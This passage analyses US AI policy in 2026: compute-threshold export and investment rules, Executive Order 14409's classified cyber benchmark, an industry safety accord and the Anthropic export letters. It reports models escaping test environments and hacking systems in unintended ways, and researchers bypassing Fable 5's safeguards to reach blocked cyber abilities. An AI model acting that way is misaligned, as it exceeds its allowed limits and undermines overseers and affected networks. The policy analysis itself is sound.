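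The Commerce Department also argued that it had merely told the public how it would use its enforcement discretion. It compared the announcement with two immigration policies that GAO had found exempt from review: a 2018 policy of prosecuting everyone who entered the country illegally, and the end of a program that returned migrants to Mexico while they awaited hearings. GAO answered that neither policy had changed people's rights under immigration law, whereas Commerce had suspended licensing and reporting requirements for a whole industry.

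GAO found a closer precedent in its own January 2026 decision about a credit-union regulator that had used a press statement to drop a requirement to report overdraft income. GAO also quoted Commerce's claim that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties". That claim is hard to reconcile with calling the policy an internal matter.

GAO has the stronger argument. An agency that lacks the staff to pursue every violation has to choose which ones to pursue, but Commerce told every exporter that none of the rule's requirements would apply, and it set no end date.

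The decision is often cited for its statement that the AI Diffusion Rule "remains legally in effect" until Commerce finishes rescinding it. Commerce, which has renounced the rule, did not dispute this and told GAO that the framework would stay in the Code until the rulemaking was complete.

### The legal position since then

The law firm Pillsbury concluded from the decision that the rule was still in effect and that no legally valid action had excused companies from complying. But GAO cannot make Commerce enforce the rule. An American developer that moves 4E091 weights abroad without a required licence is relying on a policy that Commerce could reverse without a new regulation. The chance of a penalty today is low, but the risk of a reversal probably still matters to a large company that expects to deal with BIS for many years.

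The Code supports GAO's reading. On 12 August 2026, eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*, a continuously updated government edition, still contained the full entry on model weights (4E091), including the threshold of 10^26 operations and both exemptions. BIS had not changed that entry since January 2025, although it had changed neighboring entries on chip-related software and technology, for example by adding the United Arab Emirates to the destinations for which some items need a licence.

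No formal rescission is known as of December 2026, but one remains possible. In August, the eCFR carried a notice that documents already in the Federal Register would modify title 15, but the page did not identify the affected entries. The safest description is that 4E091 was legally in effect in mid-August 2026, probably still is, and has never been enforced.

Of the surviving federal rules based on compute, 4E091 comes closest to a risk class for American frontier systems. It uses the 2023 order's threshold, applies to American developers and exists because BIS considered the models dangerous. But it addresses the danger that weights will reach an adversary, so its only duty concerns where the weights go. It does not help the government find out which models are dangerous, and it excludes open-weight models. BIS also did not need it to act against particular models, as its June 2026 licence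 letters to Anthropic showed.

### Treasury's outbound investment rule

The other surviving regulation, part 850 of title 31 of the Code of Federal Regulations, took effect on 2 January 2025. It covers US persons' investments in certain companies connected with China, including Hong Kong and Macau, that work on semiconductors, quantum technology or AI. Treasury issued it under Executive Order 14105 of August 2023, which President Biden based on the emergency powers act. Trump did not revoke that order when he revoked Executive Order 14110 and other orders on 20 January 2025.

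Treasury prohibits some investments and requires investors to report others. For AI, it sorts them partly by the intended use of the system and partly by how much compute the Chinese developer used to train it. The thresholds in sections 850.217 and 850.224 are very different from those in the other federal instruments:

| Instrument | Models in general | Models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Consequence above the threshold |
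|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 order, interim figures | 10^26 operations | 10^23 operations | Developer reports to the government |
| Classification 4E091 | 10^26 operations | No separate threshold | Licence to export unpublished weights |
| Outbound rule, prohibition | 10^25 operations | 10^24 operations | US person may not invest |
| Outbound rule, notification | 10^23 operations | No separate threshold | US person notifies Treasury |

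The rule can also cover an investment because of the AI system's purpose, whatever its training compute. Treasury prohibits investment in a company developing AI exclusively for military use, government intelligence or mass surveillance, or intending its AI for such a use. Investors must notify Treasury about investments involving some other systems, including ones intended for cybersecurity, penetration testing or the control of robots. Because these tests depend on purpose rather than capability, a general-purpose chatbot that was excellent at finding software flaws would not meet them unless its developer intended it for such a use.

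The notification threshold is low by current standards. GPT-3, from 2020, would exceed it about threefold. The prohibition threshold is harder to apply to a model near it, such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which used an estimated 9.7 × 10^24 operations. On that figure, an American fund buying shares directly in DeepSeek would have to notify Treasury, but the model's compute alone would not bar the deal. If the true figure were a few percent higher, the compute alone would bar it.

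Treasury's biological threshold for prohibition is ten times the one in Biden's order. The Chinese protein model xTrimoPGLM exceeded the order's threshold but would fall below Treasury's, though still above the general threshold for notification. Two parts of the same administration, working about a year apart, evidently had very different views of how much extra caution biological data required.

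The investor has to find out whether a company's training compute exceeds a threshold. Under part 850, a US person is responsible for what a reasonable and diligent inquiry would have revealed, so a fund cannot avoid the rule by not asking. If the investment is notifiable, the fund generally has 30 days after closing to notify Treasury. Compute is a workable measure because an investor would find it much harder to test an unreleased model for weapons-related abilities before buying shares.

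### The defense act for fiscal 2026

In December 2025 Congress gave outbound investment controls their own statutory basis through the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, part of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026. The act extended the program to more countries, including Russia, Iran and North Korea, and more technologies, including hypersonic systems. Treasury has 450 days from enactment, until about mid-March 2027, to issue new regulations.

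The act left part 850 in effect until Treasury writes new regulations, so the thresholds of 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 operations probably still apply in December 2026. Treasury could change them in the new regulations. The program is more durable than it was in January 2025, when it depended on an executive order that a president could have withdrawn. The compute figures are still set by regulation, which makes them easier to update as training becomes more efficient.

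The outbound rule regulates where American money and expertise go and does not classify American frontier systems by risk. An American company could train a model with 10^27 operations without incurring any obligation to Treasury under part 850. The rule could apply to that company if it formed a joint venture with a Chinese AI developer, but the duty would come from the investment. The rule does not require safety tests, protection of weights or limits on release for the models it does cover, and Treasury would have little power to impose such duties on a developer in Beijing.

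## The covered frontier model in Executive Order 14409

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directs federal agencies to develop a test of what an American model can do. Neither of the surviving compute rules requires such testing. The order created a class called the "covered frontier model" for models that cross a classified threshold of cyber capability. This class is the closest federal successor to the dual-use foundation model, and it improves on the 2023 definition by requiring a test. But it covers only cyber capability, and developers can choose not to take part.

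### From Mythos to the signed order

The order followed Anthropic's April 2026 announcement of Mythos, a model with advanced cyber abilities. Its text in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), does not mention Mythos or any other model. In section 1, Trump writes that advanced AI makes the country stronger but also introduces "new national security considerations", and he rejects "overly burdensome regulation".

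Trump postponed the signing in May, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The signed order cut the period of early access to advanced models from 90 days in earlier drafts to a maximum of 30. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports the same cut, but the two outlets are sister publications, so this is weaker confirmation than a report from an unrelated outlet would be.

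*White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) describes the signed text as nearly identical to a draft that Politico published on 22 May. This is compatible with the accounts of 90-day drafts, because changing 90 days to 30 would leave almost all of the text as it was, or those drafts may have been older than the leaked one. Either way, officials had probably settled the main design by 22 May.

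The administration did not present the order as a return to Biden's approach. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) begins its account of Trump's record on AI with the removal of Biden's "overreaching and harmful AI policies". But the Congressional Research Service notes that some of the tasks in the new order resemble those in Executive Order 14110. The Service also compares covered frontier models to technologies with both civilian and military uses, such as lasers and avionics, although Trump's order does not use the term "dual-use".

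### How a model enters the class

Section 3 of the order gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August 2026, to set up the scheme. The lead agencies are the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian government networks. The Commerce Department ran the 2023 reporting scheme but has only a consulting role in this one, through NIST. The order does not mention CAISI.

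Section 3(a) requires the agencies to "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a method of scoring them. The agencies must then determine the score, or other level of performance, at which a model becomes a covered frontier model.

The order leaves the design of the benchmark to officials, and small choices could change which models qualify. In the simulated network attack that CAISI used in July, for example, a threshold of one success in ten would have included Kimi K3 and the two best models, while a threshold of five in ten would have excluded K3. Allowing more attempts or more computing time per attempt would tend to raise scores.

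The order also leaves open whether agencies should test a model with its safeguards on, and whether they should fine-tune it first. Biden's definition settled both points by disregarding safeguards and including models that someone could easily make dangerous. If the NSA tested only the version a developer planned to sell, a model that refused to write exploits might score low even though it was able to write them.

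The NSA's director makes the determination. The director must first consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and officials in the Department of War, but does not need their agreement.

The order is less clear about who decides whether a particular model has crossed the threshold. It assigns "such a determination" to the NSA director, but the only determination in the preceding sentence is where to set the threshold. Under section 3(b), a developer can engage "the Federal Government", not specifically the NSA, to find out whether its model qualifies. The natural reading is that the director sets the threshold and the agencies apply it together, but the wording would also allow the director to do both.

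The agencies can share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a developer has no right to see how its model scored. The developer could learn that its model is covered without learning which tasks the model completed or how close it was to the threshold.

Because the agencies must maintain the benchmarking process, they can presumably add harder tasks and move the threshold as models improve. Biden's order required regular updates to its technical conditions, but Trump's order sets no schedule for revising the threshold. Outsiders might not know if the NSA changed it.

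### What happens to a covered model

Section 3(b) directs agencies to design a voluntary framework for working with developers. Suppose a company plans to give a new model to a group of banks and utilities on 1 October and to the public on 1 November. If it chose to take part, the process would go roughly as follows:

1. While still developing the model, the company asks the government whether it is a covered frontier model.
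2. The agencies assess the model's cyber capabilities and compare them with the threshold.
3. If the model is covered, the company gives the government access to it, starting no earlier than 1 September. The government has to protect the model from theft, leaks and misuse by insiders, and respect the company's intellectual property.
4. The company and the government choose the "trusted partners" that will receive the model early.
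5. The partners receive it on 1 October and can use it to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems.
6. The company releases the model to the public on 1 November.

The government's 30 days of access come before release to the trusted partners, who get the model before the public. Washington Technology describes the order as asking for 30 days of access for the government and certain infrastructure operators together, but the order's text gives the government access first. The order sets no minimum period for either group, so a company could give the government a week and its partners another week before releasing the model to everyone.

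The order also has no procedure for responding to a finding that a model is dangerous. If the government found that a model could break into power companies' networks, section 3 would not let it delay the release or require a fix. Biden's NSM-25 at least directed the AI Safety Institute to recommend ways of reducing a serious danger. Under Trump's order, officials could still make recommendations informally, and a company that had volunteered its model would have reasons to listen.

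Early access for trusted partners is meant to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. A model that is good at finding software flaws is useful to both attackers and defenders, so defenders who get it first can fix some of the flaws before attackers have the same tool. To support this, Section 2 of the order requires CISA to help agencies, state and local governments, and organizations such as rural hospitals and community banks obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. It also requires the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators to coordinate the search for flaws, check the ones they find and distribute patches.

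The deadlines are poorly sequenced, because CISA had until 2 July to issue directives and guidance on access to covered frontier models, but the threshold defining those models was not due until 1 August. Funding is also a problem. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order relies on existing appropriations and that the Treasury did not specifically request funding for the clearinghouse for fiscal 2027.

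### What the licensing clause rules out

Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing new AI models. An agency therefore cannot cite section 3 as authority to make companies wait for approval.

The clause limits only what section 3 authorizes, so it is not a general ban on licensing. Section 5 preserves agencies' powers under other laws. Later in June, the Commerce Department used its powers under export control law to send Anthropic licence letters about particular models.

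The clause also does not mention reporting. BIS could use its information-gathering power under the Defense Production Act to require every developer of a covered frontier model to report its red-team results. This would not conflict with section 3(c), because a reporting requirement is not a licence. It would combine a capability threshold with compulsory reporting, which neither order did, though nothing in Trump's order suggests that he wanted this.

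Section 4 is the closest the order comes to a binding rule for private parties. It directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under existing laws on identity fraud, computer crime and wire fraud. These laws apply whether or not the AI model used is a covered frontier model.

### Comparison with the 2023 class

| | Dual-use foundation model, October 2023 | Covered frontier model, June 2026 |
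|---|---|---|
| Measure | A verbal description of dangerous capabilities, with training compute as the basis for reporting | Performance on a cyber benchmark |
| Range of risks | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack, evasion of human control and other serious risks | Cyber capability |
| Who decides | No official for the definition; companies could calculate their own compute | The NSA director sets the threshold |
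| Publicity | Public definition and thresholds, confidential company reports | Public procedure, classified benchmark |
| Duty on developers | To report on training, security and red-team results | None |
| Legal basis | Defense Production Act for the reporting duty | The president's general authority over agencies |
| Legal force in December 2026 | None since 20 January 2025 | Binds agencies but not developers |

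The new measure is better at identifying dangerous models trained with little compute. A cyber benchmark could identify a highly capable model like DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose training compute was far below the 2023 threshold, but only if someone tested the model.

But the 2023 order made it easier for the government to find models to test, because it required companies to report large training runs in advance. Under the new order, a company can train a model of any size without releasing it or telling the government. The government might learn about the model from the news or through an existing testing agreement, but section 3 gives it no right to find out.

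Like the voluntary agreements with CAISI, the new scheme lets the government examine a model itself instead of relying on the developer's tests. The new order adds a threshold, so the results could lead to an official classification.

The narrower range of risks is a loss. A model that could help an amateur make a pathogen, but was mediocre at hacking, would meet Biden's definition but not Trump's. This may not happen often with general-purpose models, since developers tend to improve many abilities at once. It is more likely with specialized biological models, which Biden's order covered through a separate compute threshold.

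Trump relied only on general presidential authority, without a specific legal basis, but that is enough to tell agencies to build a test and invite companies to use it. His definition is as easy to revoke as Biden's was.

### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the voluntary framework in August 2026 but did not publish it, which the order allows. Most of what is known about it comes from Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*, which relies on unnamed people briefed on White House meetings with industry. Companies the White House did not invite to the meetings lacked the details.

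According to Axios, the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. Axios found no clear definition of "state-of-the-art" or of a national security risk. The framework excludes open models and states that nothing in it restricts such models once their developers have released them.

This wording does not match Section 3(a) of the order, which makes no distinction between open and closed models and bases the class on cyber capability alone. Axios's sources may have been paraphrasing, or the framework may require a model to be closed and state-of-the-art as well as cross the NSA's threshold. The agencies may also have widened the class to include other national security risks, such as biological weapons. Companies could agree to that in a voluntary arrangement even though the order does not ask for it.

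Because of the words "state-of-the-art", a model that qualified in August could drop out of the category by December if its competitors improved, although it would be just as useful to an attacker. With a fixed threshold of cyber capability alone, the model would stay covered, and more models would qualify as the technology improved. Frontier status under NSM-25 also depended on how a model compared with others, but NSM-25 avoided this problem by keeping a separate class for dangerous models. If Axios's wording is accurate, the new framework has merged the two classes.

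Kimi K3 would be outside the reported class because Moonshot planned to publish its weights and because K3 was well behind the best models on cyber tests. It would remain outside even if the NSA had set its threshold as low as one complete network attack in ten attempts. A company might keep a model's weights private for six months before publishing them, and Axios does not report whether the framework would treat the model as open or closed during that time.

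Axios also reports that officials from several parts of the administration, not only the NSA, would take part in the review. During the 30 days, the models would be stored in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who used them and limits on employees' access. Axios does not specify whether these are the developer's employees or the government's. Limits on the developer's staff would reduce the risk of someone inside the company misusing a powerful model before release, while limits on officials would mainly protect trade secrets.

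Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. Testing at that stage gives a more accurate picture of what customers will get, because post-training can change a model's abilities considerably. But the government then learns about a dangerous model late, after months in which someone could have stolen its weights. A developer that has already announced a launch date will also be less willing to make major changes.

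Axios's sources expected the framework to leave out many companies with less advanced systems. They did not know which organizations would count as trusted partners or whether foreign governments could be among them. The choice of partners matters commercially as well as for security, because early access to the best model for finding flaws could be valuable to any bank or software company, and its competitors might not get it.

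Section 3 does not require companies to report incidents, such as a model escaping its test environment or a criminal using it in an attack, and Axios mentions no such rule in the framework. A review before release cannot replace incident reports, because some failures appear only when many people use a model or connect it to new tools. The government would depend on the developer, a victim or a journalist to tell it about those failures.

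### The order of 29 September

Trump signed another executive order, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", on 29 September 2026. It directs federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents, except in documents whose wording comes from statute. The order's stated reason is that today's frontier systems do much more than imitate parts of human intelligence, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026).

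Giella quotes the order's definition of "Super Intelligence", which covers all technologies that count as "artificial intelligence" under section 9401(3) of title 15 of the US Code. That statute covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. In federal documents, the term therefore now includes spam filters, although superintelligence ordinarily means a hypothetical intellect far beyond human ability. The order does not create a separate class of extremely capable models.

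The definition does not depend on compute or tested ability. The passages Giella quotes from the order concern terminology, and neither they nor Giella's account of the order mentions the NSA's threshold or any new duty for developers. The term "covered frontier model" therefore means the same as it did before 29 September, even if an agency now calls such a model an SI model.

The order might still lead to a new class. According to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026), it gave Trump's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. That period ended on 28 November, and it is unclear whether the adviser delivered a draft. A definition that applied only to systems above some level of ability would define a capability class, but it would have no legal effect until the president, an agency or Congress adopted it.

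Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California's agencies to continue using "artificial intelligence" instead of the new term. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, predicted that Congress would reserve "SI" for language models at or near superintelligence. Lieu's usage would distinguish models by capability, which Trump's definition does not. Federal agencies have mostly complied with Trump's order, although Giella found both terms on State and Energy Department web pages.

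### The industry accord

On the same day, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Nvidia is mainly a chipmaker. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign.

The two-page accord applies to companies that train and deploy frontier models, and it calls for four layers of control. An example shows how they would work. Suppose a model escapes from a test environment and enters another company's computers:

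- The developer's internal controls should prevent this or detect it. They cover a model's capabilities and alignment during both training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
- A separate internal team checks that the monitoring worked and that the company fixed the problem.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are effective.
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these groups and makes sure that the company fixes what they found.

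Mascellino notes that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which models went beyond their test environments. In response, the accord requires controls against models that hack or enter systems in unintended ways. But the reports go to the company's board, and neither Mascellino nor the Indian news agency IANS mentions a requirement to send them to the government.

The accord covers more risks than Executive Order 14409, including biological and chemical dangers, which Biden's definition covered and Trump's order omits. Its provisions on alignment and unintended hacking also come close to Biden's concern about models that evade human control. But it sets no capability threshold, and neither account reports a definition of a frontier model, so each company can presumably decide which of its models the accord covers.

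Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, compared the controls to large corporations' financial controls, according to IANS's *Pichai backs White House AI safety accord* (2026). The comparison is useful, but the accord lacks some of the safeguards that apply to corporate finances. US law requires listed companies to have independent audits, and a federal board inspects the auditors. AI companies can choose their own evaluators, who have no equivalent of the accounting profession's detailed standards. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which might eventually fill that gap.

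Trump called the accord "morally binding" and "all self-regulating". IANS confirms that it creates no regulator and no legally enforceable standards. A company that publicly promised outside audits and then failed to arrange them could still face a complaint under ordinary consumer protection law, but any penalty would be for misleading the public, not for having a dangerous model.

The accord states that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described the accord as a start. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more cautious and said that how to address AI's "very real risks" was still under discussion.

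### The Super Intelligence Force

At the signing, Trump said the administration was considering a committee of about ten people to monitor the industry, but announced no members or powers. On 4 October he announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner. It is unclear whether this is the committee he mentioned at the signing.

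Little is publicly known about the task force. Giella credits Clayton's task force with recent guidance on corporate AI compliance, but that guidance comes from the Justice Department's Super Intelligence Task Force. The two may well be separate groups, since the director of national intelligence does not work for the Justice Department. Justice Department guidance of this kind usually explains how prosecutors will judge a company's efforts to obey existing law. It does not normally create new duties, and Giella does not describe this guidance as defining a class of models.

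The force could still indirectly affect the threshold for covered frontier models. Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the intelligence community, which includes the NSA. This gives Clayton a natural channel to the NSA director, who sets the threshold. But Section 3 gives the director of national intelligence no specific role, and the NSA director would not need the force's approval to change the threshold.

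### Arguments over the order's design

Secrecy is the most distinctive feature of the new class. The government has good reason to hide the benchmark's tasks, since developers could train models on them and attackers could learn from them. But this does not justify hiding the framework, which contains definitions and procedures. Without seeing the framework, companies cannot plan for it, and Congress cannot easily judge whether the threshold is too high. The government could keep the tasks secret and still publish a general description of the threshold, such as the ability to complete a long attack on a defended network without human help.

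The NSA both sets the standard and has a large part in judging models against it, with no appeal for the developer and no outside check on the tests. It also spies on foreign networks, so it has its own interest in models that find unknown flaws. It might want to study or use such a model when the public would be better served by fixing the flaws quickly. The NSA also helps run the Treasury's clearinghouse, which is supposed to coordinate fixes.

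However, few civilian agencies could match the NSA's knowledge of cyberattacks, and Biden had already used NSM-25 to ask it to develop rapid classified tests. Several other officials must be consulted on the threshold, and Axios reports a review involving several parts of the administration. The lack of an appeal is also less serious while designation carries no penalty. If agencies later attached compulsory duties to the label, a developer would have a much stronger case for seeing and challenging the evidence.

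The exclusion of open models is harder to defend. Nobody can recall published weights, so a review could prevent harm from an open model only before release, but the reported framework does not cover these models. The administration has supported open weights since its 2025 AI Action Plan, and the best open models have trailed the best closed ones, which reduces the immediate danger. Many open-model developers are Chinese companies that would be unlikely to volunteer. But these are weak reasons for excluding an American company that wanted a government test before publishing its weights, since the review could remain voluntary and would not restrict anyone.

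The order does not address biological weapons or loss of control, which reflects a broader change in policy. The Congressional Research Service describes a shift from AI safety, which includes aligning models with human values, to AI security. One advantage of a narrow class is that cyber tasks are easier to score than biological ones, because a program either breaks into a computer or does not, while testing whether a model can help someone work with a pathogen may require trials with human novices. CAISI can also test for biological risks under its separate agreements, but those agreements have no public threshold, so no level of biological ability can put a model in a federal class. The accord covers these abilities only through companies' own controls.

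The administration's main defense is that cooperation works better than regulation. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance argued this when the White House announced the accord. Trump argued that companies have strong reasons to prevent failures because their reputations and businesses are at risk. He also said the Justice Department, FBI and CIA would pursue criminals who misuse the technology. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, denied that innovation and safety conflict.

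A developer has reason to avoid an embarrassing failure, but much of the harm from a cyberattack falls on the hospital or utility attacked, and a company racing its competitors may accept more of that risk than the public would. Prosecution is also a limited remedy because it comes after the damage and many attackers are abroad.

Cooperation let the administration set up a scheme in two months without waiting for Congress, and a willing company may provide tools and advice that a hostile one would not. But the Congressional Research Service warns that major developers might decline to join, the criteria might be too narrow, and the review might be too short to find the risks. Collecting sensitive details about the best models in federal systems would also create an attractive target for hackers. Companies that take part may have to answer probing questions about their training data, model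 designs and red-team results.

How many companies volunteer will also depend on what they expect the government to do with what it learns. A developer might welcome help securing its model but hesitate to reveal a dangerous ability to an administration that can restrict the model under another law. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress examine this problem, because within weeks of signing an order that disclaimed licensing, the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

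## The June 2026 export orders on named models

On 12 June 2026, ten days after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the Commerce Department used export control law to require Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign person use either of two named models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic shut both models down worldwide. Commerce withdrew the requirement on 30 June, before any court had ruled on it. According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), the US government had never before used export controls to pull a commercial AI product, as opposed to hardware, off the market.

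### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the general public. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* explains that Mythos 5 was a version of the same model without the strict safeguards on biology and cyberattacks, available only to a small number of trusted organizations. Soon after the launch, researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, reportedly found a way around Fable's safeguards and gained access to cyber abilities that Anthropic had meant to block.

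The government and Anthropic disagree about how serious the bypass was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarizes the government's case as presented by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. Sacks said that the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) replied that officials had given the company only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. The company said the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without any bypass. It added that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours before the launch trying to defeat Fable's safeguards, and nobody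 had found a method that worked universally.

Some outside experts sided with Anthropic. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that more than 100 cybersecurity researchers objected to the ban because it hampered legitimate defensive work. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* quotes a researcher who had reviewed the findings and thought Amazon's team had asked only what ordinary defenders would ask. But a bypass that finds minor flaws in a demonstration might be able to do more, and the government may have had evidence it did not release.

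Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, which reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. He gave no reason for the restrictions and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story in News Times. The licence requirement covered users abroad and foreign nationals in the United States, including those on Anthropic's staff. Under the export regulations, an engineer in San Francisco on a temporary work visa counts as a foreign person.

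The document was an is-informed letter, which BIS uses to tell one company privately that it now needs a licence for a given export. BIS does not have to publish a draft or take comments first. It has used these letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, often before issuing a public rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of the Anthropic letter unprecedented because it applied to every foreign national in the world.

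The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans who could lawfully have kept using both models. The UK's AI Security Institute, which was evaluating the models at the time, also lost access. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, suggests that a total shutdown may also have served a political purpose. However, the difficulty of checking nationality is enough to explain the shutdown for a company with hundreds of millions of users.

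### The exemption and the withdrawal

After two weeks of daily talks, Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June, first reported in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. The letter let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 without a licence to organizations listed in an annex, to their foreign employees and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time and left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*.

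Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. That makes sense if Commerce was mainly worried about who could use the cyber abilities. Mythos 5 went to organizations the government had vetted, while anyone with an account could try to get around Fable 5's safeguards.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reports that the company had agreed in return to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed. Bove calls the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government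 standoff* (2026).

The commitments brought back a form of compulsory reporting, but only for Anthropic. Unlike the reports under Biden's 2023 order, Anthropic's had to cover how people used its models after release. Anthropic accepted these terms, which no regulation set, while Commerce was blocking its most valuable products. The threat of a new licence requirement gives it a strong reason to comply.

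### OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release its next model, GPT-5.6, to everyone on 26 June, but at the government's request it released the model only to a small group of trusted partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" in a post quoted in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

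OpenAI is not known to have received an export letter. The company described the limited release as a short-term step while it worked with officials on a "repeatable process for future model releases". How much control the government had over the list of partners is less clear. Semafor described the partners as approved by the government, while OpenAI said only that it had told officials about their participation.

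### The two legal grounds

Lutnick cited two provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out:

- 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, authorizes Commerce to impose interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
- 15 CFR 744.22(b), part of the Export Administration Regulations, lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for particular exports if there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia.

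Under the regulation on military intelligence, BIS has a plausible reason to worry about these models, because a foreign intelligence service could use a model that finds unknown software flaws and writes working attacks. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities give that concern a factual basis. But the rule covers specified countries and uses, and Lutnick applied it to a programmer in Toronto as well as to an intelligence officer in Beijing. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that he also did not explain which military uses he had in mind.

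The government could defend the breadth of the order as a precaution. If Fable's safeguards did not work and Anthropic could not tell its users apart, a ban limited to Chinese and Russian intelligence would have been hard to enforce. Rozenshtein thinks Commerce would have to make roughly this argument. It depends on whether the safeguards were adequate, which is disputed.

The statute on emerging technologies suits a worldwide control better because it applies to the technology itself rather than to particular buyers. It still authorizes controls only on the export or transfer of technology. Both grounds therefore require that a model count as a controlled item and that letting someone use it count as an export.

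### Whether a model is controlled technology

The export regulations cover physical goods, software and "technology", meaning information required for the development, production or use of another item. Model weights fit these categories best, and BIS had already controlled exports of some weights under classification 4E091. Rozenshtein notes, however, that the weights never leave Anthropic's servers when a customer uses Fable. A control on weights alone would have affected Anthropic's foreign employees but not its ordinary users.

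Lutnick's letter named the models, not their weights. Mayer Brown writes that this would be the first time Commerce had treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. The regulatory definition of technology includes the word "models", but that wording dates from 1996 or earlier, long before systems like Fable existed. Lutnick also did not identify any item that required Fable or Mythos for its development, production or use.

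Rozenshtein suggests that Commerce could instead treat some of a model's answers as technology. If a controlled item is software for conducting cyberattacks, an answer might qualify by giving the information necessary to develop it. This theory addresses the danger directly, and a company plainly releases an answer by sending it to a user. But the theory fits the June order badly. Harvard Law Review objects that the letter restricted the models as a whole and named no controlled items that their answers would help to create. Most questions people ask a chatbot have nothing to do with cyberattacks, so the theory would more easily justify requiring companies to block certain answers than banning all foreign use.

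The same essay raises a possible exemption for software that a company has distributed widely. This exemption seems a weak argument for Anthropic because its customers received the model's answers, not the software.

### Whether using a model is an export

When a person in Toronto sends a question to Fable, Anthropic's servers receive text and send text back. The weights, network design and source code do not move. According to Reddie, access to a capability crosses the border, whereas export controls assume that an item moves from one country to another. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) similarly describes the order as extending technology-transfer laws to the mere use of a model.

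To apply export controls to foreign nationals inside the United States, the government needs the concept of a deemed export. When a company releases technology or source code to a foreign person in the country, the law treats the release as an export to that person's home country. A foreign engineer at Anthropic who works directly with the weights probably receives such a release, while a customer typing questions probably does not. When BIS revised its definitions in 2016, it explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that neither is theoretical or potential access, because the person must learn something about the underlying technology.

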